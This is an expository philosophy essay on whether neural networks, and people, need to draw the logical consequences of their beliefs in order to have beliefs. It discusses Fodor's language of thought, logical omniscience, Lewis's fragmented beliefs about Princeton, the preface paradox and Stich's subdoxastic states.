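# Whether AI systems must draw the consequences of their beliefs in order to have beliefs

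## Beliefs, inference and sentence-like structure

In philosophy, a belief is the state of taking something to be true. People explain one another's actions largely by citing beliefs and desires, and they now often explain the behavior of artificial neural networks, the learning systems behind chatbots, in the same way. They might say, for example, that a model looked for a copy of a file because it thought the file was missing. Philosophers disagree about whether such explanations can be literally true of a network. Much of the disagreement concerns inference, the process in which beliefs combine to produce new ones.

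Suppose Anna takes an umbrella when she leaves for work. The ordinary explanation is that she believes it is raining, believes that an umbrella keeps rain off, and wants to stay dry. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) points out that the belief about rain would not lead anyone to take an umbrella without the belief about umbrellas and the desire to stay dry. The explanation also relies on an inference that usually goes unstated. From her two beliefs, Anna forms a third, that she will stay dry if she takes the umbrella, and this third belief connects with her desire. If she had not put the first two beliefs together, she could have held both and still left without the umbrella.

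When Anna believes that it is raining, she believes a proposition, which is something true or false that a declarative sentence can express. "Snow is white" and the German "Schnee ist weiss" are different sentences that express the same proposition. Anna might also hope, fear or doubt that it is raining, and philosophers call all such states, including belief, propositional attitudes. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, gives a practical reason for caring about both the proposition and the attitude. If the concepts "kill" and "humans" are active in an AI system, the system may be representing "kill humans" or "don't kill humans", and we need the whole proposition to know which. We also need to know the attitude, because a system that represents a war may believe that one has broken out or may have one as its goal.

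Most of what a person believes is not on her mind at any given moment. Someone asleep still believes that Paris is the capital of France. Philosophers call a stored belief like this "dispositional". It becomes active, or "occurrent", when she calls it up to answer a question or make a plan. Anna may have had her belief about umbrellas since childhood, but it helps explain what she does this morning only because it became active together with her new belief about the weather.

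### How much inference belief requires

On the strictest view, a believer has to believe everything that follows from her beliefs. Logicians express this with a function Cn, which takes any set of sentences and returns all of its logical consequences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* (2006) gives three conditions on it:

- A ⊆ Cn(A). Every sentence in a set follows from the set.
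- If A ⊆ B, then Cn(A) ⊆ Cn(B). Adding sentences never removes a consequence.
- Cn(A) = Cn(Cn(A)). Drawing the consequences of the consequences adds nothing new.

A belief set B is logically closed when B = Cn(B). Since B ⊆ Cn(B) holds for any set, closure requires only that Cn(B) ⊆ B, meaning that B already contains everything that follows from the beliefs in it.

A set of beliefs is closed if it contains everything that follows from its members. No finite list of beliefs can be closed, because "it is raining" entails "it is raining or Caesar had red hair", and any other sentence could replace the one about Caesar. A closed set also contains every logical truth, however long the proof. In classical logic anything follows from a contradiction, so a person with closed beliefs, two of which contradicted each other, would believe every sentence in the language. Theorists of belief revision,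 who study how a set of beliefs should change when new information arrives, know that nobody's beliefs are closed, but they keep the assumption because it simplifies the logic. Isaac Levi, one of the founders of the field, interpreted a closed set as what a person is committed to believing, rather than what she does believe.

A more modest demand is that a believer also believe the obvious consequences of her beliefs. Someone who believes that there are eight planets presumably also believes that there are fewer than nine, fewer than ten, and so on, and it is implausible that she stores each of these beliefs separately. Daniel Dennett suggested that a person believes whatever she could swiftly derive from what she stores. Swiftness is a matter of degree, so this suggestion draws no sharp line between what she believes and what she could merely work out. It also needs a limit on the number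 of steps. Long proofs consist of short, obvious steps, so if she believed everything she could reach by repeating such steps without limit, she might well believe everything that can be proved from what she stores.

Functionalists, who define mental states by their typical causes and effects, have a looser version, on which reflecting on the beliefs "P" and "if P then Q" typically causes the belief that Q, unless the person was already committed to denying Q. Nick Zangwill turned the same pattern into a norm, on which anyone who believes that P, and that P implies Q, ought to believe that Q. A norm can apply to people who break it, so his version allows someone to have beliefs despite a good deal of bad reasoning.

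Inferential integration is a still weaker requirement, because it doesn't make any particular consequence compulsory. Anna's belief that it is raining has to be able to combine with many of her other beliefs and goals, though not with all of them and not every time. The belief that leads her to take an umbrella should also be able to lead her to bring in the washing, or to wonder whether the match will go ahead. The umbrella explanation seems to presuppose about this much integration. If Anna's state had no effect except to make her pick up umbrellas, there would be little reason to call it a belief about the rain.

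Some philosophers would require only a few fixed causal links. Fred Dretske built his theory on indicators, internal states whose function is to occur only when a certain condition holds. For example, certain marine bacteria carry tiny magnets that line up with the Earth's field. In the northern hemisphere, following the magnet takes a bacterium downwards, away from surface water whose oxygen is toxic to it. The magnet therefore indicates where the safe water is. Dretske did not think the bacteria have beliefs, because they lack an integrated set of such indicators, acquired partly by learning and ready to guide behaviour. But he thought that exactly how rich the set must be was a question of terminology.

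The least demanding standard requires no inference. Chalmers suggests that a thermostat plausibly represents that the temperature is 60 degrees and has the goal that it be 70. He calls these states generalized propositional attitudes rather than beliefs and desires in the ordinary sense, and the category is broad enough to include the map-like states of mice and bees. It may well be useful to engineers, but it is not enough by itself to recover the explanation of Anna's behaviour, which relied on a belief she had to infer from two others.

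### The language of thought

A representation has sentence-like structure if it is built from reusable parts in a grammatical order and processing responds to both the parts and their order. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Language of Thought Hypothesis* breaks the idea into two conditions. The system must have a combinatorial syntax, with simple representations and compound ones whose parts are themselves simple or compound. It must also have a compositional semantics, in which the meaning of a compound depends on what its parts mean and how they are arranged. "John loves Mary" and "Mary loves John" express different propositions because they arrange the same parts differently.

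According to the language of thought hypothesis, thinking operates on inner representations with a sentence-like structure. The idea is medieval, and the philosopher Jerry Fodor revived it in 1975. The inner sentences need not be in English, and introspection does not reveal them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Language of Thought Hypothesis* gives the example of a thinker who has the inner sentences "whales are mammals" and "Moby Dick is a whale" and transforms them into "Moby Dick is a mammal". On this view, to believe that whales are mammals is to have an inner sentence with that meaning in the role of a belief, available for reasoning and planning.

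Fodor's reason for linking inference to structure starts from a question about mechanism. A brain is a physical object, and physical causes act through properties such as shape, charge and position. Yet thinking tends to lead from true beliefs to true beliefs. How could a physical process manage that, if it has no access to the truth of anything? Modern logic suggested an answer. Take modus ponens, the rule that licenses this step:

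> If p, then q.
> p.
> Therefore q.

Following modus ponens takes three operations: find a representation of the form "if p, then q", check whether p matches another representation that the system holds, and if it does, write down q. A machine can carry out all three by responding to form alone, without any grasp of what p and q mean, and the conclusion will be true whenever the premises are. This requires the conditional to have p and q as parts, and the p inside it to be recognisably the same item as the p that stands alone.

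Suppose a creature's beliefs lack sentence-like structure. It enters one internal state when P is the case and another when both P and Q are, and the two states have nothing physical in common. An engineer could wire the state for "P and Q" to cause the state for "P", but that wiring would do nothing for "R and S". Modus ponens would require far more wiring. A mind with 1,000 simple beliefs could hold 999,000 conditionals leading from one of them to another (1,000 × 999), and if each conditional were an unstructured state, each would need a separate connection before the right conclusion could follow. With sentence-like structure, a single operation covers them all, including conditionals the thinker has never met before.

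In their 1988 paper *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture*, Fodor and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn argue that we don't find minds that can make some inferences of a given logical form but not others. For example, nobody infers that John went to the store from either "John and Mary went" or "John and Mary and Susan and Sally went", but fails to infer it from "John and Mary and Susan went". The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this regularity inferential coherence.

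Fodor held that the representations a thinker's rules work on must be explicit, but that the rules themselves need not be stored. Dennett had objected that a chess program can be disposed to bring its queen out early, and its opponents can benefit from knowing this, although no line of the program contains that instruction. Fodor replied that a rule may be built into the way a system operates.

The argument is an inference to the best explanation, so its strength depends on the alternatives. The best-known alternative is the map. If you move a mountain further north on a map, its distance from the coast and the direction of the path to the oasis change automatically. In a list of sentences, each of those changes would require a separate inference. Map symbols can also be recombined freely, so a river and a mountain can appear in any arrangement. But the negation of a map is not a map, and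 it is hard to see how one would draw "if it rains, the match is off". Maps therefore handle spatial consequences well but handle modus ponens, which was Fodor's model of reasoning, badly. He makes a good case that sentence-like structure is sufficient for general inference, but the case against belief in networks depends on whether it is also necessary.

### Neural networks and distributed representation

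A neural network consists of simple units joined by connections, each with a numerical weight. A unit multiplies the numbers it receives by the weights on its incoming connections, adds up the results, applies a simple function and passes the outcome on. Training gradually adjusts the weights over many examples to reduce the network's errors. A language model is a neural network trained to predict text, and developers often train it further to answer questions and carry out tasks. The weights stay fixed after training, but the activations, which are the numbers the network computes as it processes an input, vary with the input. According to Chalmers, stored beliefs would be in the weights and active beliefs in the activations.

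Learned networks generally use distributed representations, in which information about one item is spread across many units or weights, and each of these helps to store many items. A designer could instead let one unit stand for Paris and another for France. In a network with distributed representations, no single place holds the sentence "Paris is the capital of France" and nothing else. Fodor and Pylyshyn described the networks of their day as attempts to produce intelligent behaviour without storing or operating on structured symbolic expressions, with the weights as the only memory.

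### The argument against belief in networks

Put together, these ideas yield an argument:

1. Explanations by belief depend on inference between beliefs.
2. Such inference needs sentence-like states.
3. Learned networks lack sentence-like states.
4. So explanations by belief do not apply to learned networks.

People reason systematically, and Fodor and Pylyshyn concluded from this that the human mind is not a network of this kind at the level of thought, even if a network of neurons implements it. The argument above applies similar premises to machines, but we can't assume that machines think.

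The conclusion follows only if "inference" means the same thing in (1) and (2), and philosophers use the word in several ways. Millière and Buckner (2026) survey these uses in *The Philosophy of Language Models*. Paul Boghossian holds that a thinker infers only if she takes her premises to support her conclusion. Jake Quilty-Dunn and Eric Mandelbaum describe a basic sort of inference that requires no such reflection but takes place between language-like representations under a logical rule. Buckner has defended a minimal notion that allows inference over maps and similarities, without sentences or strict logic. If inference is by definition a step between language-like states, (2) is trivially true, but a defender of the argument must still show that Anna's taking an umbrella depends on inference in that sense. On the minimal notion, (1) is easy to accept but (2) looks false.

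The simplest way to reject (1) is to require only fixed causal links, or no inference at all. Chalmers's generalized attitudes allow something close to this, but they are not ordinary beliefs.

More philosophers would reject (2). Defenders of maps think another format can support the necessary inferences. Dispositionalists and interpretationists do not define belief by its inner format. Dispositionalists hold that to believe something is to be disposed to act, speak and reason in the ways typical of that belief. Interpretationists such as Dennett and Donald Davidson hold that a system has whatever beliefs and desires best make sense of its behaviour as rational. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the appeal of both views with Rudolfo, an alien who steps out of a spacecraft and becomes a tax lawyer and football fan. It seems natural to say that Rudolfo believes a field goal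 is worth three points, whatever is inside his head. Fodor could grant this and still ask what, other than sentence-like states, could produce such a wide and orderly pattern of behaviour. The dispositionalist and interpretationist reply therefore works best against (2) as a claim about what belief is. If (2) is about what it takes to build a believer, it needs evidence from actual systems.

Such evidence bears even more directly on (3). A network might develop sentences even if its designers put none into it. Millière and Buckner warn against treating the task a network was trained on as a full description of what it does afterwards. They cite a network that learned to follow variables in short programs by a method that did not depend on which variables or values were involved. Other critics of (3) argue that a pattern of activation can have constituents that later processing can extract,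 even though they are not literal pieces of the pattern. Fodor and Pylyshyn themselves allowed that a network can implement a system of symbols. Premise (3) is thus a claim about what particular networks have learned, and could be true of some and false of others.

Eliminativists, who think that beliefs do not exist, can accept (4) and extend it to people. If the human brain is also a network without separate, sentence-like beliefs, then explanations that appeal to beliefs fail for people too.

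In this argument, (1) requires only that beliefs combine where an explanation relies on their combining. This is easily confused with the much stronger claim that nothing has beliefs unless its beliefs are logically closed, meaning that it believes everything that follows from them. Language models don't meet that condition, and neither do people. No one believes all the theorems that follow from the arithmetic they accept, and a sane person can have contradictory beliefs about the streets of their own town. Rejecting the stronger claim does not affect (1) to (4). For the same reason, finding a consequence that a model failed to draw does not establish (4). Anna misses many consequences of her beliefs, but she still took the umbrella because she believed it was raining.

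## A man with inconsistent beliefs about the streets of Princeton

David Lewis (1982), in *Logic for Equivocators*, used himself as an example of someone whose beliefs contradict one another. Lewis, a philosopher at Princeton University, used to think three things about the town:

- Nassau Street runs roughly east–west.
- The railway nearby runs roughly north–south.
- The street and the railway are roughly parallel.

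Lewis used "roughly" to mean within 20 degrees. If the street is at most 20 degrees off east–west and the railway at most 20 degrees off north–south, the angle between them is at least 90 − 20 − 20 = 50 degrees, so they can't be parallel to within 20 degrees. Any two of the beliefs could be true together, but not all three. Lewis eventually put the three beliefs together and concluded that the street and the railway both run roughly northeast–southwest.

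Lewis describes no journeys, but we can imagine some. Before walking west along Nassau Street late one afternoon, he puts on a hat with a brim, because he believes that the street runs east–west and infers that the sun will be in his eyes. On a northbound train at the same time of day, he sits on the right, because he believes that the railway runs north–south and infers that the sun will come in from the left. When a visitor asks for a walk that never crosses the tracks, he tells her to stay on Nassau Street, because he believes that it runs alongside them. These are ordinary explanations by belief. Each relies on an inference, as the explanation of Anna's umbrella did, and each works even though his beliefs conflict.

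If Lewis's beliefs were logically closed, the explanations would all fail. His beliefs about the two directions entail that the street and the railway are not parallel. He also believes that they are parallel, which entails that either they are parallel or Princeton is in Peru. Together, these consequences entail that Princeton is in Peru, and any other sentence follows in the same way. Lewis would therefore believe that the sun will come in from the left, that it will come in from the right, and that there is no sun. His beliefs could not explain why he sat on the right, because they would support sitting on the left just as well.

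### Logical omniscience

In the standard logic of belief, which the logician Jaakko Hintikka published in 1962, a person's beliefs are closed under logical consequence. The logic describes her beliefs using possible worlds, which are complete ways things could be. Let W be the set of worlds compatible with everything she believes. She believes that p if and only if p is true in every world in W.

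Suppose she believes that p and also believes that if p then q. Both are true in every world in W. In any world where both are true, q is also true, so q is true throughout W, and she believes that q. The same reasoning works for every valid argument, however long, because the conclusion of a valid argument is true in every world where its premises are true. A theorem of logic is true in all worlds, so she believes every theorem. Philosophers call this the problem of logical omniscience.

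Lewis's case is worse still. No world makes all three of his beliefs true, so W is empty. Every sentence is then trivially true in every world in W, since W contains no world where it is false, and he therefore counts as believing everything.

Robert Stalnaker knew about this problem but still defended the possible-worlds picture in his book *Inquiry* (1984). He started from the role of belief in explaining action. On his account, to believe something is, roughly, to be disposed to act in ways that would satisfy one's desires if it were true. Beliefs therefore explain an action through the possibilities the person allows for and those she rules out. If two sentences are true in exactly the same possibilities, they express the same belief, even if their wording differs.

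Stalnaker must then explain how anyone can be ignorant of a theorem. Part of his answer is that the ignorance is about words. Schwarz gives an example in *Logical omniscience*. A man walking around in a T-shirt is sure that it is warmer than 10 degrees Celsius, but says he doesn't know whether it is warmer than 50 degrees Fahrenheit. These are the same temperature, but he doesn't know which temperature "50 degrees Fahrenheit" refers to. Similarly, someone who seems not to know a theorem may instead not know that a certain string of symbols expresses a truth.

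This works for some cases, but Schwarz also describes a poor chess player who makes a move that allows checkmate in two. The player knows how every piece moves, and if a friend talked him through the mate, none of the steps would be new to him. He understands all the words and has all the information, but he hasn't put it together.

Stalnaker had another way to treat cases like this and Lewis's. A person can be in several belief states at once, each with its own set of worlds, and she believes that p if at least one of those states entails it. If one state entails p and another entails q, she believes both, but she does not believe "p and q" unless a single state entails it. Each of her actions can still be rational, because some coherent view of the world guides it, even though no single view guides all of them.

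### Memory, clutter and the preface paradox

Other reasons to reject full closure don't depend on any theory of possible worlds. The most obvious is lack of time. A truth table for checking the consistency of 100 logically independent beliefs needs a row for each combination of true and false, which comes to 2¹⁰⁰ rows, or about 1.3 × 10³⁰. At a trillion rows per second, the check would take about 40 billion years, roughly three times the age of the universe.

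Memory is a tighter limit. *Rationality and the Structure of Human Memory* (Cherniak, 1983) draws on the psychology of its time, which distinguished a large long-term memory from a short-term memory that holds about six meaningful items, each for less than half a minute unless rehearsed. Only beliefs in short-term memory can serve as premises. Someone working through a long proof may establish that a = b and, some pages later, that b = c. She would assent to either if asked, but she may wonder whether a = c and fail to find the answer because she isn't thinking of both equations at the same time. We don't conclude from this that she never believed that a = b.

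Cherniak added that long-term memory is organised rather like a filing system, and that people are less likely to connect beliefs from different files. At least a decade before Alexander Fleming discovered penicillin, many microbiologists knew that moulds cause clear spots in bacterial cultures, and that a clear spot means bacteria aren't growing there. But they seem to have filed the moulds under laboratory nuisances and the meaning of clear spots under theory, and they did not consider that moulds might release something that stops bacteria. Cherniak concluded that a believer has to make some of the useful inferences from her beliefs, but not all of them.

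Closure may not be desirable even for someone with unlimited time and memory. Gilbert Harman argued in *Change in View* (1986) that most consequences are not worth having. A person who drew every disjunction that follows from "it is raining" would fill her mind with clutter. There is no clutter if, as Dennett suggested, she can believe such things without storing them. But Harman also argued that logic determines what follows from what, not whether we should believe the conclusion, because we can always give up a premise instead. When Lewis saw where his beliefs led, he dropped his beliefs about the two directions, rather than infer that Princeton is in Peru, and kept the belief that the street and the railway are parallel.

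The preface paradox, which David Makinson described in 1965, would arise even for a thinker with a perfect memory. A historian writes a book that makes 100 claims, and she has checked each one and believes it. She also knows that careful historians make mistakes, so she writes in the preface that the book contains at least one error. Each of her 101 beliefs, including the one in the preface, seems reasonable, but they can't all be true.

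Suppose she gives each claim a probability of 0.99, and suppose the claims are independent, so that a mistake in one makes a mistake in another neither more nor less likely. The probability that all 100 are true is

> 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37,

and the probability of at least one error is about 0.63. Closure would require her to believe that the book is free of errors, because that follows from the 100 claims taken together. Yet by her own reckoning it is more likely than not that the book has one. The independence assumption matters here. If the claims all rested on a single archive and stood or fell together, the probability that they are all true could be as high as 0.99. But history books usually draw on many sources, and small doubts add up.

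Lai (2025), in *Fragmentation and the Preface Paradox*, tries to remove the conflict by arguing that the historian's beliefs are divided. If she had a unified body of beliefs and perfect access to it, Lai argues, she would have no grounds for doubting the book, so her preface shows that her beliefs are not unified. This seems wrong. If her evidence makes each claim 99 per cent likely, each has a 1 per cent chance of error even when she has perfect access to that evidence. A historian who held all 100 claims in mind at once would arrive at the same 0.37 probability that they are all true. Lai points out that the preface would be absurd in a book with only two claims, both fresh in the author's mind. The arithmetic explains that too, since the chance of an error in such a book is only about 2 per cent.

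Lai mentions several philosophers who save closure by denying that the historian is justified in believing the individual claims. But most everyday beliefs have less than 99 per cent support, so people would then have very few justified beliefs.

### Fragmentation

Lewis explained his own case by saying that his beliefs had been divided into fragments. One fragment included the belief that Nassau Street runs east–west, another included the belief that the railway runs north–south, and both included the belief that the street and the railway are parallel. Different fragments guided him in different situations, and they never all guided him at once. Something counts as one of his beliefs if it is true according to at least one fragment. The conjunction of all three beliefs was not true according to any fragment, so he never believed it.

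This lets Lewis keep classical logic. He was arguing against logicians who wanted to weaken the rules of inference so that a contradiction would no longer imply "Princeton is in Peru". Lewis replied that the rules are fine and that the trouble comes from combining premises from different fragments. Even the uncontroversial step from two sentences to their conjunction can lead from things he believed to something he didn't. An inference from a single premise is always safe because it draws on only one fragment.

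Lewis was inclined to think that each fragment is itself logically closed, though he admitted that this would take "some strenuous defending". If the street runs within 20 degrees of east–west and the railway within 20 degrees of the street, then the railway runs within 40 degrees of east–west. One of his fragments, if closed, therefore implied that the railway does not run roughly north–south, while the other contained the belief that it does. More seriously, a closed fragment contains every theorem of logic, so dividing a mind into closed fragments explains how it can contain contradictions but not how it can be ignorant of logic.

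Adam Elga and Agustín Rayo have worked out a version that deals with both. Elga and Rayo (2019), in *Fragmentation and information access*, describe a man called Jack, who has a neighbour named Beatrice Ogden in apartment 23-H. If someone asks him how he knows Beatrice Ogden, he answers at once that she is the person in 23-H. If someone asks him who lives in 23-H, he groans and can't come up with the name. Does Jack believe that Beatrice Ogden lives in 23-H? A plain yes wrongly predicts that he can answer both questions, and a plain no wrongly predicts that he can answer neither. Elga and Rayo therefore describe a mind with an "access table", which lists the information available for each task. A table for Lewis might look like this:

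| Task | Information available |
|---|---|
| Walking in town | Nassau Street runs east–west, and the railway is parallel to it |
| Travelling by train | The railway runs north–south, and Nassau Street is parallel to it |

Elga and Rayo prefer to say that someone has a belief when the table as a whole predicts enough of the behaviour typical of that belief. They reject the view that a person believes whatever appears in some row of the table, because her information for one task may conflict with her information for another, and she would then too easily count as believing both a claim and its negation. Strictly, then, a belief is a pattern across tasks, and only the available information changes with the task.

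Tables also allow a person to be good at logic without being omniscient. In *Fragmentation and logical omniscience*, Elga and Rayo (2021) show why this is hard. Suppose a rational person must be at least as confident of an obvious consequence as of whatever it follows from. Then her confidence can't fall anywhere along a long chain of obvious steps, so she must be at least as confident of the last line as of the first. Elga and Rayo avoid this result by requiring her to respect only logical connections involving the sentences she is attending to at the time.

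They illustrate the idea with John Watson, whom an associate of Professor Moriarty offers a bet. It costs £5 and pays £100 if the following sentence is true, where S means "it is sunny" and W means "it is windy":

> ((S and not W) or S) and (not (W and S) and ((S and W) or W))

At first glance Watson thinks the sentence might well be true. Then he sees that "(S and not W) or S" is true exactly when it is sunny, and "(S and W) or W" is true exactly when it is windy. The part between them rules out its being both sunny and windy, so the sentence can't be true, and he declines. Each step makes one small piece of logical information available to him, and he needs all of them to see the contradiction. In this model inference takes time and effort, and Watson can rationally decide whether to spend any on it.

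### Can fragments predict anything?

Norby raises the most serious objection to this in *Against fragmentation*. In Norby's version of Lewis's story, a man called Magellan sometimes gives directions that fit two of his beliefs about the streets and sometimes gives directions that fit a third. A defender of fragmentation explains this by saying that different fragments are active at different times. But if a fragment is active just when the beliefs in it are guiding what Magellan does, this amounts to saying that he acts on a belief whenever he acts on it. To predict his directions, we need to know beforehand which fragment will be active. And if psychologists found out what makes him use one belief rather than another, Norby argues, their findings would fully explain his directions without any mention of fragments.

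Norby also considers the weaker claim that a person who believes something will act on it in some circumstances. That claim is too weak to distinguish belief from other states. Suppose a friend says that the man with the gold tooth stole her hat. You know the tooth isn't gold, but you go along with the description to keep the conversation moving. You are then acting as if the tooth were gold, though you don't believe it is.

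Elga and Rayo's account of belief as a pattern across the whole table handles the gold tooth fairly well, since going along with a friend for one conversation produces very little of the behaviour typical of the belief. They grant that a table with a separate row for every occasion would list what a person did without predicting anything, so they use broad tasks instead. In one of their examples, a witness picks thin, bearded men out of police line-ups but helps a sketch artist draw a fat man without a beard. Another witness might do the reverse. Both are confused about the beard, but their tables distinguish them and can be used to predict what each will do at the next line-up.

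Different ways of dividing the same beliefs also lead to different predictions. Lewis put the belief that the street and the railway are parallel into both of his fragments, so he should never have expected them to cross at a steep angle. Norby puts Magellan's corresponding belief into a fragment of its own, so Magellan should expect his streets to cross when he relies on his other two beliefs.

In a 2000 study that Elga and Rayo cite, Stephan Lewandowsky and Kim Kirsner asked experienced bushfire commanders to predict how simulated fires would spread. Fires tend to follow the wind and to run uphill, but in the crucial cases a light wind blew downhill, so the two tendencies conflicted. When the researchers described a fire as one that crews had to bring under control, the commanders mostly expected it to go with the wind. When they described an identical fire as a back burn, which firefighters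 light on purpose to deprive a larger fire of fuel, the commanders mostly expected it to go uphill. Anyone who knows the description can therefore predict which piece of knowledge the commanders will use, which is what Norby asked for.

Norby could still reply that the description is a cue and that "fragment" adds nothing. The word adds something only if beliefs become active in groups, so that a cue for one also activates the others. Norby doubts that memory works this way, because a picture of an octopus may activate someone's beliefs about octopuses but not her beliefs about spiders, even if the same memory system stores both. The bushfire study doesn't settle whether beliefs become active in groups. Lewis's own case gives fragmentation little support here, because he worked out his fragments only after noticing the conflict, and an observer couldn't have used his account to predict which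 one he was about to use.

Schwarz's chess player raises a different problem for fragmentation. He can easily combine two or three of the relevant facts and act on the result, but he can't do this with seven or eight. If the facts were divided between fragments, we would expect him to have trouble with some of the pairs too. A limit on how much he can hold in mind at once, like Cherniak's six items, fits this pattern better. So fragmentation is probably only part of the reason people miss what follows from their beliefs.

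None of this shows whether beliefs have sentence-like structure. Lai reports that Jake Quilty-Dunn and Eric Mandelbaum take fragmentation as evidence that beliefs are stored representations, since a mind can keep contradictory ones in separate places. Elga and Rayo don't specify how the mind works internally, and their tables could describe creatures built in very different ways. A single map can't show a street running in two directions. But according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a mind might contain more than one map, though it would then need some mechanism for relating them.

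Lewis's case shows that a person can have beliefs that are neither consistent nor closed under logical consequence. His belief about the railway explained his choice of seat because it combined with his belief about the afternoon sun. It didn't need to combine with his belief about Nassau Street. Explaining his actions by his beliefs therefore still depends on inference, but only among the beliefs that bear on what he is doing. The case doesn't settle how much a belief must combine with others.

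## What separates a belief from an unconscious rule of grammar

English speakers know that in "John said that Bill hurt him", "him" can mean John but not Bill, though few could say why. Their minds presumably hold information about how pronouns work, which affects what they say and how they understand other people. But it would be odd to say that a six-year-old believes a rule of grammar. Stich (1978), in *Beliefs and Subdoxastic States*, called such states "subdoxastic", meaning roughly "below belief". They help cause beliefs, such as the belief that Bill hurt John, without being beliefs themselves.

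Stich pointed to two differences. The first is that people can normally become conscious of a belief by attending to it, and can report it. They can't do this with the rules of their grammar, and Stich remarked that writing a grammar would be much easier if they could. The second is inferential integration. Stich called beliefs "inferentially promiscuous" because almost any belief can help lead to almost any other, given suitable further beliefs. A rule of grammar leads only to beliefs about what people have said and whether their sentences are grammatical.

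One of Stich's examples concerns the linguist Noam Chomsky. Stich doesn't specify the rule, but suppose that r is the rule that a pronoun such as "him" can't refer back to the subject of its own clause. A lecturer tells Maria, a student who trusts him, that if English has this rule, Chomsky is seriously mistaken. The inference is a simple modus ponens:

> If r, then Chomsky is seriously mistaken.
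> r.
> Therefore Chomsky is seriously mistaken.

Maria believes that if English has rule r, Chomsky is mistaken, and her language system has applied r thousands of times. Yet when a friend asks her whether Chomsky is mistaken, she says she has no idea. Then she reads in a textbook that English has rule r, and she draws the conclusion at once. Her language system hasn't changed, but she now has the belief she needed to draw the conclusion. Applying the rule unconsciously was not enough. She would have drawn the same conclusion even if the textbook had been wrong about English.

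Maria could also have worked r out by making up sentences and noticing which readings sounded wrong. But then she would have inferred r from her beliefs about those sentences, much as a linguist does. Lewis missed a consequence of his beliefs about Princeton, but he only had to think about them together to see it. Maria can't use the rule as a premise until she acquires a belief about it.

Subdoxastic states are just as isolated from beliefs that might have produced them. Stich's example comes from the vision scientist Béla Julesz, who showed people two patterns of random dots, one to each eye. The patterns were identical except that a patch of dots in one was shifted sideways, and viewers saw the patch in front of the other dots or behind them. Their visual systems must have registered the mismatch between the patterns, though the viewers were aware only of depth. You could come to *believe*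 there is a mismatch by reading an instrument or being told by someone you trust, but probably none of your beliefs could put your visual system into the state that registers it.

In *Thought* (1973), Gilbert Harman argued that we infer how far away things are from cues such as overlapping surfaces, and that the chain of inference starts with the stimulation of the retina. He counted these stimulations as beliefs because we use them in inference the way we use beliefs. But he had trouble saying what they are beliefs about, since most people know nothing about their retinas, and he suggested that their content might be impossible to put into words. Stich agreed that perception probably involves inference, but he gave up the assumption that only beliefs can take part in inference. His view seems better because it doesn't commit us to beliefs that nobody can state. It also means that a system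 could do a great deal of inference without having beliefs, if each inference stayed within a specialised part of the system.

### Evans's rat

Gareth Evans made a similar contrast in 1981, and *How Can the Theory of Meaning be a Philosophical Project?* (Wright 1986) sets it out in detail. A rat gets sick from a certain food and avoids it from then on. Evans thought that if we casually say the rat believes the food is poisonous, we add nothing to the report that the rat got sick from the food and now avoids it.

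A person who believes that a substance is poisonous may avoid it and warn her family, or, if she wants to murder them, make sure that they eat it. She may swallow a little more every day to try to build up a tolerance, or take just enough to get out of an obligation. Her belief is, as Evans put it, "at the service of" indefinitely many projects, depending on what else she believes and wants. The rat's state has only one use. Wright adds that we might begin to change our minds about the rat if it kept its young away from the food, moved some of it to a rival's feeding place and slipped a little into the experimenter's tea.

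Real rats may be more flexible than this one, but the argument requires only that a creature with such rigid avoidance be possible. Evans seems right about such a creature.

Evans used the comparison to argue against the idea that speakers have unconscious beliefs about the meanings of words. Suppose someone unconsciously "knows" that "bald" applies to bald things. This knowledge helps her understand sentences containing the word, but it's hard to think of any other purpose it could serve. Wright thinks it is an even weaker candidate for belief than the rat's information about the food. We can imagine what a rat with other desires would do with that information, but he can't think of any desire that would make a speaker use her unconscious knowledge of "bald" for anything else.

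### Three kinds of flexibility

In *The Varieties of Reference* (1982), Evans proposed a further requirement, the Generality Constraint. Grzankowski (2022), in *Generalized generality and non-propositional attitudes*, states it as follows:

> Anyone who can think that a is F ...

Someone who can think that Sally is tall and that Mary is short can also think that Sally is short and that Mary is tall. She doesn't have to believe these things or infer anything from them. *Varieties of the Generality Constraint* (2011) quotes Evans as requiring only that she have the "conceptual resources" for the thought, so a blow to the head that prevents her from thinking it isn't a counterexample. Evans contrasted thought with the way the brain locates sounds. The brain must represent the speed of sound and the distance between the ears, but we don't expect it to be able to represent the speed of light or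 the distance between any other two things.

Serving many goals, combining with many premises and recombining concepts are separate requirements, though philosophers often discuss them as if they were one. A state can meet one and fail another. For example, a program that proves theorems might combine any premises we typed in, yet have no goal except printing the results. An animal's knowledge of its surroundings might help it find food, water or shelter without ever combining with information about anything except places.

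A toy language that Evans invented shows that recombination can occur without the other two. It has ten names and ten predicates, which make 100 sentences of the form "John is bald". One speaker might understand it using 100 separate states, one for each sentence. Another might have only 20, one for each word, with each state helping her to understand ten sentences. We could tell the speakers apart by how they learn and forget. The speaker with 20 states would understand a new sentence as soon as she knew both of its words, and if she forgot "bald" she would stop understanding all ten sentences that contain it. Her states recombine perfectly, but they serve only one goal, understanding sentences, and they don't combine with her beliefs about anything else.

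A representation can serve many goals without having sentence-like structure. A map, for example, can guide someone to the station, the hospital or the pub.

Combining with many premises doesn't always require sentence-like structure either. Marley-Payne's *Against Intellectualist Theories of Belief* describes someone who wants to hang a Klee painting between the fridge and the oven, and who works out whether it will fit by picturing the painting and the kitchen. This inference may well use images rather than sentences. Stich's promiscuity requires more, because it connects almost any belief to any other through conditionals, and the two halves of a conditional can be about completely different subjects, such as pronouns and Chomsky's reputation. Maps and images are bad at representing conditionals, so this promiscuity gives Fodor a stronger argument than Anna's umbrella does. Sentence-like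 structure would be the best explanation, but promiscuity doesn't strictly entail it, since an engineer could in principle wire up a finite number of such inferences one at a time.

Recombination comes closest to requiring structure of some kind. But the speaker with 100 separate states can also understand every combination of name and predicate, so the constraint doesn't strictly entail reusable parts. Only her pattern of learning and forgetting would reveal that her states are separate. Map symbols also recombine. Evans preferred to explain the structure of thoughts by saying that a thinker exercises several abilities together, rather than that thoughts are made of parts.

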